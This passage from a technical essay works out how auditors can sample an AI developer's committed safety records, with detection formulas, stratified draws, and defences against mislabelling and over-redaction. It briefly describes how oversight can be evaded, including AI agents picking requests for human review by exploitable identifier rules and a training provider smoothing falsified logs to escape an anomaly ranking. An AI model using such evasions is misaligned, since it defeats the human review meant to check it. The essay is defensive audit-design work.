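1 − (1 − d × m/N)^k.

With 100 bad records, 300 openings and reviewers who recognise seven bad records in ten, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.979^100, or about 88 percent, compared with 95 percent for perfect reviewers. On average, these reviewers catch as many bad records in 300 openings as perfect reviewers would in 210. The auditor would need to open about 420 records to get back to 95 percent. The upper bound on the share of bad records also rises, from 3/m to 3/(d × m). If these reviewers find nothing wrong in 300 records, the bound is about 1.4 percent of the list.

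When very few records are bad, opening more records can't make up for weak review. If one record is bad and d is 0.7, an auditor who opens all 10,000 has only a 70 percent chance of finding it. With two bad records, the chance of finding at least one is 91 percent.

The auditor could have a second person read every opened record. If the two readers' mistakes are independent, together they recognise 91 percent of the bad records they see, and the chance of a finding from 300 opened records rises from 88 to 94 percent. In the same reading time, one person could read 600 different records, which would raise the chance to almost 99 percent. A larger sample therefore uses reviewers' time better, but a second reading may be easier to negotiate because it exposes no more of the developer's files.

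All these figures assume that reviewers miss bad records independently of one another. Suppose instead that all 100 bad records have the same subtle fault, and there is a 30 percent chance that the reviewers don't know how to spot it. They will then recognise either every bad record they open or none of them. The chance of a finding is 0.7 × 0.953, or about 67 percent, and no sample size can raise it above 70 percent. Reviewers with different training would help more than a larger sample in this case.

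For records that the developer can't produce, however, d is 1, because anyone can notice that a record is missing.

### Repeating the audit

Small samples become more useful if the bad behaviour continues. Suppose the developer adds ten bad records every quarter, and the auditor opens 300 of each quarter's 10,000 new records. Each audit has a 74 percent chance of missing all ten. If the draws are independent, the chance that four audits in a row miss is 0.74^4, or about 30 percent, so the auditor has about a 70 percent chance of catching at least one bad record within a year. That chance rises to 91 percent after two years and passes 95 percent in the tenth quarter.

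Each of these draws counts, unlike in re-drawing, so the auditor's chance of finding a problem rises with each audit. But the company may have released several models in the meantime, and a finding after two years comes too late to affect how safe they were at release.

Repeated audits are much less useful against a single breach. If the developer forged one approval in the first quarter and behaved well afterwards, later audits of new records cannot find it. The contract could let the auditor sample old lists again, since the commitments remain valid. Four separate samples of 300 records from the first quarter's list would have about an 11 percent chance of finding the forged approval. If the developer forged one approval every quarter, quarterly audits of new records would take almost 25 years to reach a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

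### Financial audits and nuclear inspections

Accountants call this kind of search discovery sampling. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, auditors use it to find out whether a problem they expect to be rare occurs at all. They choose a confidence level and the lowest error rate they would consider unacceptable. If the sample contains no errors, they treat the true rate as lower than that. Investigators of contaminated buildings can use the same mathematics. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a guide from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, has them divide every surface into equal squares, perhaps ten centimetres across, and calculate the chance that at least one sampled square is unacceptable.

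An auditor of financial controls can often tolerate a few deviations in a hundred, because a payment may be correct even if the invoice lacks a signature, and other tests check the amounts directly. If the auditor can tolerate 2 percent, a random sample of 149 items with no deviations is enough for 95 percent confidence that the rate is below that limit. An auditor of safety records could reasonably accept a similar rate of missing dates on routine test logs, but even one release in a hundred without the required evaluation would be too many.

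Nuclear inspectors base their sample size on the harm they want to prevent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It focuses on the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Inspectors work out how many items in a store a country would have to tamper with to obtain that much, then sample enough items to have a chosen probability of finding at least one that was tampered with. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* (2022) explains that calculating this probability requires simplifying assumptions, for example that the country takes the same amount from every item it tampers with.

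The agency's formula for the sample size is an approximation. Krieger and Burr compared it with the exact formula in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*. In every case relevant to safeguards, the exact formula gave the same sample size or one at most three samples smaller. This makes little difference unless samples are very expensive, and the approximation is good enough for a records audit.

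The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent. If ten of 10,000 records were bad, an auditor would need to open 221, 670 or 2,056 records to have those chances of finding at least one of them. The IAEA also uses seals, surveillance and unannounced inspections, so a 20 percent chance from one sample doesn't have to deter a country on its own. An auditor of safety records who has few other sources of evidence should be more reluctant to accept such a low probability.

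The agency's glossary also distinguishes the selection probability, which is the chance that the sample includes a defective item, from the identification probability, which is the chance that a measurement shows the item to be defective. The IAEA's term "detection probability" combines the two, but here P is the selection probability alone and d is the identification probability. According to the glossary, an inspection planned for 90 percent may achieve less because measurements can miss defects. A records audit planned for 95 percent will fall short for the same reason unless the auditor allows for d when choosing m.

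### Checking files in remote storage

Computer scientists faced a similar problem when people began to store large files on companies' machines. A storage company might lose some of a customer's data and hide the loss to protect its reputation, or delete files that nobody reads and sell the space again. Downloading everything to check would be slow and expensive. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) proposed that the customer ask the company to prove it still has some randomly chosen blocks of the file.

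A later and fuller account, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives an example of the same size as the invented audit. If the company has corrupted 1 percent of a file's 10,000 blocks, a customer who checks 460 random blocks has a more than 99 percent chance of detecting it. The exact formula shows that 448 blocks would be enough. In the paper's experiments, sampling cut the time needed to check a 64-megabyte file from 1.8 seconds to 0.4.

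Ateniese and colleagues also say that sampling doesn't give a satisfactory guarantee if only a few blocks are bad. Even one changed bit may make an encrypted file unreadable. They solve this by adding spare data before storage. For example, the customer calculates two extra blocks from four original ones, so that any four of the six are enough to recover the original data. To do lasting damage, the company has to destroy three blocks from the same group of six. The customer encrypts and shuffles the extra blocks so that the company can't tell which blocks belong together. The company would then have to destroy a great many blocks to be likely to hit three from one group, and random checks would probably catch that.

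Safety records have no exact equivalent, because good records can't undo a release that nobody properly approved. But a developer could record evidence of each important decision in many places, such as the evaluation log, the committee's minutes, the signature system and the deployment record. If an improper release showed up in 20 records, a sample of 300 would have about a 46 percent chance of including at least one of them, compared with 3 percent if it showed up in only one. The real chance of finding the breach would be lower, because the reviewer would also have to recognise it from the sampled record. A deployment record with no matching approval number would be easy to spot, but minutes that failed to mention an evaluation might not be.

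### Large training runs and rare faults

In AI governance, researchers first used this kind of calculation for chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that governments enforce rules on large training runs by inspecting a random sample of a developer's AI chips. Each chip would save a fingerprint of part of the model it was training at random moments, about once every ten days. An inspector who found such a fingerprint could ask the developer to account for the training run behind it. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period, s, is at least

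s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/aTC) × (1 − e^(−fM)))] × M/T.

Here p is the detection probability the inspectors want, H the number of computing operations in the training run, a the number one chip can do in a day, T the length of the run in days, C the number of chips the developer owns, f the number of fingerprints a chip saves per day, and M the length of the monitoring period in days. (Shavit writes M as T with a subscript m.)

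The formula is the usual one with different symbols. H/aT is the number of chips the run needs, and dividing it by C gives their share of all the developer's chips, the equivalent of k/N. 1 − e^(−fM) is the chance that a chip used in the run saved at least one fingerprint during the period, and it reduces the odds as d does. With one fingerprint every ten days and a 30-day period, this chance is about 95 percent. M/T spreads the inspections over the length of the run.

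A large training run is easy to catch because it needs so many chips. Shavit considers a developer with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a model with a trillion parameters, much larger than the models whose training he could study at the time. Training it within a year would take about 4,000 chips, or 4 percent, and 60 random inspections a year would catch it with 90 percent probability. A run the size of the one that produced OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 would need only ten chips for a year, and catching it would take about 24,000 inspections. Using fewer chips for longer wouldn't help the developer much, since inspectors would have more time to sample them.

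Shavit thought that the training runs of most concern would probably be among the largest, so the most dangerous violations would also be the easiest to find. This isn't true of safety records, where the number of bad records is a poor guide to how much harm a breach could do. A company that ran its routine tests carelessly all quarter might have hundreds of bad records, while one that released a dangerous model on a forged signature might have only one.

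Some kinds of cheating also leave very few faults for a sample to hit. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a report led by the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a developer that must prove how it trained a model. The developer could join pieces of different training runs and present them as one run. An inspector who reran any piece would get the right result, because only the joins would be false. They conclude that random checks would be unlikely to find the joins. If a record of 10,000 segments contained three false joins and the inspector checked 300 segments at random, the chance of hitting at least one would be about 9 percent.

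They recommend instead running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as checking whether the model's parameters jump abruptly from one segment to the next. Their warning concerns training records, but the same approach would suit safety records. If the developer gave each field its own leaf in the hash tree, it could open the serial number, type and date of all 10,000 records, along with each approval's references to the evaluations it relied on. A program could then check every approval for a missing evaluation or one dated after the release. It would catch a breach visible in those fields even if it occurred only once in the quarter. The auditor could use the 300 full openings to look for breaches that only a human reader would notice.

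## Directing the sample at the records that matter most

A uniform draw gives a release approval the same 3 percent chance of selection as a routine test log. This works well for catching common faults. For example, *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a company that sells access to a language model secretly answers with a cheaper one. This cheating is profitable only if it affects many requests, and the paper assumes it affects at least one in ten. About 3,000 random checks would then have a 95 percent chance of catching it, even if a check recognised a false answer only one time in a hundred. But to catch a single forged approval, the auditor has to open some kinds of record more often than others.

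### Opening every release approval

A stratum is a group of records that the auditor samples at its own rate. The simplest design for the invented developer has two strata, the 40 release approvals and the other 9,960 records. The auditor opens all 40 approvals and 260 of the rest at random, so the total is still 300.

| Bad records | Detection probability with 300 drawn from the whole list | Detection probability with all 40 approvals and 260 others |
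|---|---|---|
| 1 approval | 3% | 100% |
| 1 other record | 3% | 2.6% |
| 10 other records | 26% | 23% |
| 50 other records | 78% | 73% |
| 100 other records | 95% | 93% |

The auditor is now certain to open a bad approval and loses very little elsewhere. Opening 340 records instead of 300 would avoid that loss. Whether opening the bad approval leads to a finding still depends on review sensitivity, d.

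A clean result also becomes more useful. If all 300 records are good, the auditor can say that it found nothing wrong with any approval and, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 112 of the other 9,960 records are bad. A clean uniform sample gives a slightly lower limit, 97, but doesn't rule out a bad approval.

Financial auditors in the United States do much the same. Under *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard for audits of public companies, they should examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample. They sample only from the remaining items, and sorting these into similar groups first may let them examine fewer.

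### More groups and unequal rates

Suppose 160 of the developer's other records are exceptions and incident reports, and the remaining 9,800 are routine logs. The auditor could open all 40 approvals, 80 of the exceptions and incident reports, and 180 logs. The detection probability, P, is one minus the product of the chances that each group's draw misses every bad record in that group. If one exception and 50 logs are bad, the chances of missing them are 50 and 39 percent. Both draws miss about 20 percent of the time, so P is about 80 percent.

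The auditor can also give each record its own probability of being selected. Election auditors considered this because precincts differ in size, and a large precinct can contain more altered votes. Rivest (2008), in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, studied methods that select each precinct independently, with a probability that depends on its size. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in a paper of the same title, warn that methods designed for precincts of equal size can waste effort or give less confidence than intended when sizes vary.

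The probability of selecting a safety record could depend on how many people use the model or how dangerous the tested capability is. If three bad records had selection probabilities of 50, 10 and 2 percent, the chance of opening at least one would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98, or about 56 percent.

Unequal rates make it harder to estimate the total number of bad records. With the three groups above, each opened exception or incident report represents two records, while each opened log represents about 54. If the auditor finds two bad exceptions and one bad log, it should estimate 4 + 54 = 58 bad records. Treating the 300 opened records as a uniform sample would give 100. The auditor therefore has to note each record's selection probability.

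### Drawing whole release files

An approval may look perfect even though the evaluation it cites failed. If a reviewer has to see both records to notice, 300 uniform draws have a 0.09 percent chance of including both. Opening all 40 approvals raises that chance to only 2.6 percent, because the auditor still has to draw the cited evaluation.

When the auditor opens all 40 approvals, the rule that the developer also opens the evaluations behind each one adds a lot of work. If each approval is linked to 12 evaluations and exceptions on average, the rule adds 480 records to an audit of 300.

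The auditor could instead draw release files, each containing an approval and every evaluation and exception linked to it. The population is then 40 files instead of 10,000 records, and k is the number of files with a fault. If one release was mishandled, the auditor has to open 38 files for a 95 percent chance of finding it. If four were mishandled, 21 files are enough for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

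The result also depends on how the bad records are spread across files. Suppose each file contains everything connected with a release, 250 records on average, and 50 of the 10,000 records are bad. If every file has at least one bad record, opening any file will find one, while drawing 250 records individually would find one 72 percent of the time. If all 50 are in the same file, opening one file at random finds them 2.5 percent of the time, while the individual draws still have a 72 percent chance of finding at least one.

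*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in AFTUNE, a system that lets a client check blocks of a fine-tuning run. Larger blocks mean that recording the run takes fewer resources, but smaller blocks make detection more likely when the client checks the same share of the run.

Auditors can answer some questions only by examining a whole file, despite the cost. The PCAOB tells auditors to treat controls that work only in combination as a single procedure and judge them together. It makes sense to judge release records together too, because a release is properly approved only if the right evaluation took place, the result supported release, and the right person signed afterwards. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) similarly proposes that when audits rely on data from the audited company, regulators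 fully examine a small percentage of the audited systems, including by running them with the developers and auditors.

A mixed design is probably best for the invented developer. The auditor opens all 40 approvals, then draws ten of them at random and opens their 120 linked records. The auditor also draws another 140 records from the rest of the list. A fault visible only in a complete file has a 25 percent chance of being selected. If 100 other records are bad, the 140 single draws alone have about a 76 percent chance of including at least one.

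When each sampled item is large, auditors can check only a few. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI developers' staff to see whether they understand work that AI largely produced. Each audit covers a whole contribution, such as a change to a training method, which may include hundreds of code changes. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to use warning signs, such as evidence that nobody reviewed the code, to choose what to audit when failures are rarer.

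### ReplayAudit

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) tested this use of warning signs on training runs. The verifier recomputes only the largest changes to a model in each pass through the data, because a forger's errors should be easier to detect there. But a forger who kept every false step small could escape detection.

ReplayAudit, which Xia and colleagues described in November 2026, also checks training steps that look normal. A client pays a provider to fine-tune a model. At every step, the provider records the loss, which measures the model's error, and the size of the weight update. It commits to each record and regularly saves the complete state of the run. After the provider has sealed everything, the audit proceeds in three stages.

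1. Rank. A program scores each step by how far its change in loss and its update size are from the typical values in that run. The top 15 percent of steps form the high-anomaly stratum.
2. Draw. About 80 percent of the picks come at random from this stratum. The others are a baseline draw from all the steps not yet picked, including those left in the stratum.
3. Replay. For each pick, the auditor loads the last saved state before it, reruns the training from there and compares the results with the sealed records.

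A high score makes a step more likely to be checked, but only the replay can show that its record is false, since an unusual step may have been recorded honestly.

The formula for the detection probability has two factors, one for each draw. Let N be the number of steps, k the number of false ones, N_H the size of the high-anomaly stratum and k_H the number of false steps in it. The auditor picks m_H steps from the stratum and m_R in the baseline draw. With C(a, b) again the number of ways to choose b things from a,

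P = 1 − [C(N_H − k_H, m_H) / C(N_H, m_H)] × [C(N − m_H − k, m_R) / C(N − m_H, m_R)].

The first factor is the chance that the stratum draw misses every false step. The second is the chance that the baseline draw also misses every false step, given that the stratum draw did. If the stratum draw is certain to include a false step, P is 1. The same formula gives the figures for the invented developer, with the approvals as the stratum.

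Xia and colleagues tested the ranking on a model with 7 billion parameters, which they trained in six runs of 200 steps each. In three runs, they quadrupled the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, at five steps. In the other three, they skipped five updates. The auditor made ten picks, eight from the 30-step stratum and two in the baseline draw.

The stratum contained three of the five learning-rate deviations in every run, or 9 of 15 in all, so the chance of picking at least one was 64 percent, compared with 23 percent for ten uniform picks. But it contained only 1 of the 15 skipped updates, whereas a random 15 percent of the steps would have contained about two. In the two runs where it contained none, the chance of picking a skipped update fell to 5 percent.

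They then timed complete audits of a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 training steps. For each kind of deviation, they calculated how many picks would give at least a 90 percent chance of hitting a false step. They timed audits with that many picks on an honest run, so that no audit would end early by finding a false step.

| Deviation | False steps in the stratum | Picks, uniform | Picks, ReplayAudit | Median audit time, uniform | Median audit time, ReplayAudit | Change |
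|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

In the first setting, the auditor made two-thirds fewer picks but cut the time only by half, partly because each pick can require replaying several steps. Those extra steps can also include false ones that the picks missed. In the 200-step runs with skipped updates, ten uniform picks had a 23 percent chance of landing on a false step but a 55 percent chance of covering one during replay.

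The savings depend on information that a real auditor would not have. Xia and colleagues set the number of picks knowing how many false steps there were and how many were in the stratum. Suppose an auditor expected the first kind of deviation and made 12 picks, but the provider had skipped five updates, none of them in the stratum. By the formula, the auditor would have an 11 percent chance of hitting a skipped update, compared with 48 percent for 12 uniform picks.

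The whole procedure was also tested on a 7-billion-parameter model, with two false reports and one skipped update among 100 steps. The auditor checked its ten random picks in order. The first seven passed, but the eighth had a reported update size of zero, and replaying the step gave about 0.085. The auditor rejected the run after about 145 seconds, while the training itself took 363 seconds. This is good evidence that the parts work together, but one random audit can't show how often the procedure would catch a cheat.

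### Applying it to written approvals

An auditor of safety records could use the same two draws. A program could rank all 10,000 records by how unusual their dates and other open fields are, and put the most unusual ones in the high-anomaly stratum. These would include an approval signed two minutes after an evaluation finished, or a test that stopped much earlier than others of its kind.

ReplayAudit's proportions would be risky here, though. With 300 openings, the auditor would take 240 from the 1,500 most unusual records and 60 from everything else. A bad record that looked ordinary would have a 0.6 percent chance of selection, compared with 3 percent in a uniform draw. If 100 bad records all looked ordinary, P would fall from 95 to 46 percent. Until the auditor has evidence that the ranking works, it should put most of its openings into the baseline draw. It could get that evidence by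 inserting known faults into copies of old records and checking where the program ranks them.

Nobody can replay an approval meeting. The reviewer has to compare the approval with minutes, messages and interviews instead, so d will be lower than in a replay. Evaluation logs are somewhere in between. The auditor may be able to recalculate a score from the model's saved answers, but can't check in the same way whether the developer chose a suitable test.

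### When the developer mislabels a record

The developer writes the labels that assign records to strata, so it can try to move a bad record into a group the auditor rarely samples. If it labels an improper approval as a configuration change, the record's chance of selection falls from 100 percent to 2.6 percent, slightly less than in a uniform draw.

Xia and colleagues found that this kind of evasion could defeat their ranking. They replaced the reported figures at the false steps with smoother ones and sealed the records again. None of the false steps then reached the high-anomaly stratum, and the auditor needed 92 picks for a 90 percent chance of hitting one, compared with 74 under uniform sampling.

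Identifiers can cause the same problem as labels. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports tests in which AI agents were asked to send about 1 percent of customer requests, chosen at random, to human review. In one test, the agents chose review in 78 of 2,304 answers, and all 78 fitted a simple rule based on the request's identifier or number, such as divisibility by 100. A sender who knew the rule and controlled the identifiers could have avoided review.

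Including the labels in the commitment can protect the audit. If each label has its own leaf, the developer can open all 10,000 labels before the draw, and the auditor can check the approvals against public releases and signatures, as in the completeness tests. This is the best defence against a single hidden approval because it doesn't depend on luck. PCAOB's *AS 1105* similarly requires financial auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company produces, or to test the company's controls over it.

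The auditor should also keep a uniform draw that doesn't depend on the labels. It could draw the 260 records from all 10,000. On average, one of the 260 would be an approval that the auditor was opening anyway. Every record would then have at least a 2.6 percent chance of selection. If the developer had mislabelled 100 records, the draw would have a 93 percent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should never drop this draw to make room for additional records that look suspicious, because it is the only part of the sample that the labels can't influence.

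The auditor should count a mislabelled record as bad even if the approval inside it was proper. The label is still false, and the developer could otherwise dismiss every such discovery as a filing error. An honest mistake may deserve a milder response, but the auditor should still count it.

A developer could also put too many records into an important group. If the auditor planned to open 80 of 160 exceptions and incident reports, and the developer labelled 4,000 routine logs as exceptions, the chance of selecting each of the original 160 records would fall from 50 percent to about 2 percent. The contract should therefore fix the rate for each group instead of the number of openings. At 50 percent, the false labels would force the developer to open another 2,000 records.

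Keeping the sampling plan secret until the developer has committed to its records would make such tactics harder. Jin and colleagues rely on this in AFTUNE, where the provider commits to its records without knowing which parts of the run the client cares about most. A safety auditor could publish a hash of its plan first, then reveal the plan after the developer commits but before the draw. Staff would still guess that approvals get special attention, so this precaution can only supplement the uniform draw.

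### Picks made for cause

Sometimes the auditor has a reason to open a particular record, for example because an engineer mentioned a worrying test or two logs conflict. *Best Practices*, a guide to election audits, similarly suggests adding a limited number of targeted samples, for instance where there were major problems on election day or where preliminary results differ sharply from past voting. The developer's contract could allow 20 such picks a quarter on top of the 300.

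The auditor must report these picks separately from the random ones. If five of the 20 are bad, that doesn't mean a quarter of all the records are, because the auditor chose records that seemed likely to be bad. The PCAOB says that results from items an auditor selects for a specific characteristic "cannot be projected to the entire population".

Hand-picked records that turn out clean can also mislead. Suppose the developer's staff suggested the 20 records, and all of them were good. If the auditor added them to 260 clean random records, the 95 percent upper limit on bad records outside the approvals would appear to fall from 112 to 104, even though the developer had in effect chosen the extra evidence.

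*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies write about AI in their filings, shows how to keep the two kinds of sample separate. The researchers used a model to classify passages and first checked 200 from a pilot set of 2,000. They deliberately favored passages the model had flagged, checking 120 of those 223 but only 59 of the 1,740 that had received no positive vote from it. They then set those 200 aside, divided the remaining 26,079 passages into groups, and drew 800 more at random from within the groups. In the final analysis, each of the first 200 counted only for itself, and the researchers weighted each later passage by the inverse of its selection probability.

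The auditor could do the same by removing its 20 chosen records from the list before the random draw. If two of the 260 random records were bad, it would estimate about 76 bad records among the 9,940 still in the draw. One bad approval and five bad records picked for cause would add exactly six, for a total of about 82. If the auditor picks a record for cause after the random draw, it should report the result but leave it out of the estimate, because the random sample already represents that record.

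The auditor also needs a rule against replacing random picks with more interesting ones. In the scheme that Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors may look into a contribution they chose themselves and decide against a full audit if they explain why in writing. But they must carry out every audit selected at random to meet a required minimum. An auditor of safety records should likewise open all 260 random records, even if a promising lead turns up after the first ten.

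## Opening records while protecting their contents

After the draw, the developer has to show the selected records to someone. Handing over the complete files would usually reveal much more than the auditor needs, and some of the contents could cause harm outside the company.

### What an opened record can expose

A release approval may describe how the developer built the model, which competitors would like to know. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists architecture, training methods, training data and safeguards among the things developers want to keep private. A test log may contain dangerous questions and answers, and may also record which tricks got around the model's safeguards.

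Incident reports may quote customers' conversations. Most records name employees, and an engineer who objected to a release may not want outsiders to know. Some approvals include legal advice, and in the United States, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider can lose the right to withhold it in court.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported, identifies seven security risks of letting outsiders evaluate a model. Several, such as theft or manipulation of the model, mainly concern people who can use or inspect it. Someone who only reads records could still leak them by accident, help others bypass the safeguards, or keep a working account after the audit has ended. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues,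 2026) adds that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This is likely in records audits, because few people are qualified to do them.

### How much an audit discloses

An audit that opens 300 of 10,000 records discloses 3 percent of the list. If each quarter has its own list and the auditor samples each list once, the share stays at 3 percent. But some records matter for years, such as those of a model that customers still use. If the auditor draws an independent sample of 300 from the same 10,000 records every quarter for three years, each record has a 0.97^12, or about 69 percent, chance of staying closed. The auditor will have opened about 31 percent of the set. Twelve regulators who each insisted on drawing their own sample could together open as much in one quarter.

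The number of openings also determines the detection probability, P. With a single bad record, P equals the share of records opened, so a 31 percent chance of opening it requires disclosing 31 percent of the records. Opening the same share gives a much higher P when there are more bad records. With ten, the 12 audits together have a 97 percent chance of opening at least one.

The trade-off between disclosure and detection worsens again as P, the chance of opening at least one bad record, approaches certainty. With 50 bad records, going from 300 openings to 581 raises P from 78 to 95 percent and the disclosed share of the list from 3 to 5.8 percent. Opening another 297 records discloses another 3 percent of the list but raises P by only four points.

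If the auditor opens all 40 release approvals every quarter, random selection does not protect them. They are among the most sensitive records, so the developer has to open them in a way that protects their contents.

### Five ways of opening a record

The table goes from the most revealing method to the least.

| Method | What the auditor sees | What outsiders must trust | Main cost | Questions it can answer |
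|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The whole record, as does everyone else | Nobody | Permanent loss of secrecy | Any question the record can settle |
| Reading on the developer's premises | The whole record | The auditor | Reading time and supervision | Any question the record can settle |
| Opening some fields | Everything except the redacted fields | The auditor and whoever rules on redactions | Preparation and disputes | Those that the open fields settle |
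| Review inside trusted hardware | A verdict | The chip's maker and the reviewing program | Setting up and agreeing on the program | Those that a program can judge |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a stated property holds | The cryptography and the program that defines the property | Computing and specialist programming | Those that a formula can express |

Publication suits information that was never very secret, such as the type and date of each record, or that is no longer dangerous. Anthropic, for example, promises to reveal the details of software flaws once a fix is in place. Publishing most safety records would do more damage than the audit could justify.

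### Reading on the premises

The auditor can instead read complete records in a room at the developer's offices, under a contract that forbids disclosing their contents. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use document review rooms, escorts and background checks. They also suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, a log of the files each visitor opens, and access only to what each person's task requires. The burden is mostly staff time on both sides. If a record takes ten minutes to read, 300 records take 50 hours.

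If the developer's computer both displays the record and calculates its hash for the check, it could display an edited version and report the hash of the original. The auditor therefore needs its own computer and software, but the developer won't want a computer containing its secrets to leave the building. They could agree that the auditor brings a new laptop without wireless hardware and leaves the laptop's drive behind.

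The auditor can take away each record's position in the list, its leaf hash and a short finding. The hash reveals nothing about the record's contents without the salt. If the developer later disputes a finding, a court can order the developer to open the same record again, then check that its hash still matches the auditor's copy.

Outsiders have to trust the auditor's account of what it read. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, because there is often no third party that both the company and the public trust. Their objection is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since let METR work inside their offices. It still applies to records that a company would not show to any outsider.

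### What the auditor needs to hide

Auditors also have information they want to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues describe a privacy problem as one in which the evaluator needs something that the developer wants to hide. The problem is *mutual* if the developer also needs something that the evaluator wants to hide. For example, an evaluator wants to keep its test questions from the developer, while the developer wants to watch what the evaluator does with its model.

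In a records audit, everyone can know which records the auditor will read, but the auditor may want to hide what it looks for in them. An escort who watches the auditor work, or a log of every field it opens, could reveal this to the developer, which could then write the next quarter's records to pass. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position. They doubt that the company could have written the software without detailed knowledge of the test procedure.

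One paper found that most proposals for secure evaluation protect the developer and neglect the evaluator. It suggests, as one solution, a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. For a records audit, the intermediary could be a security firm that watches the reading room and reports only breaches of the rules. The paper predicts political resistance, since developers would have to give up some control.

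Openness also has advantages. After an early evaluation by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said that it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Secret methods require the public to trust the auditor. *P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) describes this problem in private tests of mathematical ability, where everyone has to rely on the organiser to check the problems, run the test and report the scores.

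A records auditor could commit to its checklist before the draw, as it can to its sampling plan, and reveal the checklist a year later. This would reduce the need for trust, because the developer couldn't prepare for the checks in the meantime and the auditor couldn't add a question to suit a result.

### Opening only some fields

If each field has its own leaf in the tree, the developer can open part of a record and leave the rest closed. The auditor may still be able to learn what it needs from the open parts. For example, the developer could give each employee a code and use it in every record in place of the name. The auditor could then check that approver 17 was on the list of authorised signers and did not also run the evaluation, without learning who approver 17 is.

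Election officials have had to solve a similar problem. In *SOBA*, Benaloh, Jones and colleagues (2011) wanted anyone to be able to recount an election from published electronic records and watch officials check a random sample of these against the paper ballots. But a long ballot covers many contests, so the combination of choices on it can be almost unique. A vote buyer could ask each seller for an unusual combination, then look for it in the published records.

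In SOBA, officials therefore publish a separate list of votes for each contest. Anyone can add up the votes, but nobody can see which entries in the different lists came from the same ballot. The officials commit to the links between ballots and entries without revealing them. When the draw selects a ballot, they open the links for that ballot alone, and observers compare the paper ballot with its entries.

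A developer could copy this by publishing all its evaluation results in one shuffled list and all its approval decisions in another, with a commitment to the links between them. Outsiders could count the failed evaluations, and the auditor would check the links for the sampled records. The protection would be weaker than it is for voters. Many ballots look alike once officials split them up by contest, but with only 40 approvals in a quarter, an outsider who knew the release dates could probably match many entries to models.

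### When the developer redacts too much

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, observe that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security to justify limiting outside access, and that these limits make it easier to misrepresent a system. At least one of these reasons applies to almost any safety record, so a developer could black out whatever embarrassed it and give a respectable reason each time.

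Suppose 100 of the 10,000 records are bad, and the developer redacts the field that reveals the fault in half of the bad records drawn. The auditor's chance of seeing at least one recognisable fault falls from 95 to about 78 percent. If the developer redacts that field in every bad record drawn, the chance falls to zero, even though the developer has produced every record and every hash matches.

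The best protection is to decide on redactions before the draw. When the developer commits to its records, it can label each field as open or restricted and commit to the labels too. For each restricted field, it gives a reason from a short agreed list, much as Anthropic's terms limit what the company can cut from METR's reports. The auditor can then count the restrictions, and if the developer has restricted the conclusions of 35 of the 40 approvals, the two sides can argue about that before anyone knows which other records will be drawn.

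The contract could name a third person to settle disputed redactions, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, who reads the field on the premises and rules within a week. Neither side should have the final say, because the developer has an interest in the outcome and the auditor would have to read the field to judge it, which would defeat the purpose of redacting it. Courts do something similar when a judge privately reads a document to decide whether it contains protected legal advice. The third person can also check the field's hash to confirm that the text is the one the developer committed to.

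If a redaction prevents the auditor from answering the audited question, and the third person rejects it, the developer has to open the field. If the developer still refuses, the auditor should treat the record as not produced, and therefore as bad. The auditor should do the same if the developer restricts a field that the contract says must always be open, such as the serial number or the date.

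Sometimes the third person will uphold a redaction that hides the answer to the auditor's question. They can then answer it for the auditor, for example by confirming that the hidden conclusion supported the release. If they can't, the auditor should report the record as unresolved rather than drop it from the sample. Suppose 15 of the 300 records are unresolved and the other 285 are good. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of bad records is about 1 percent if the auditor drops the 15, and between 7 and 8 percent if the auditor counts them as bad. The auditor should publish both figures, because a developer is more likely to hide a bad answer than a good one.

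### Review inside trusted hardware

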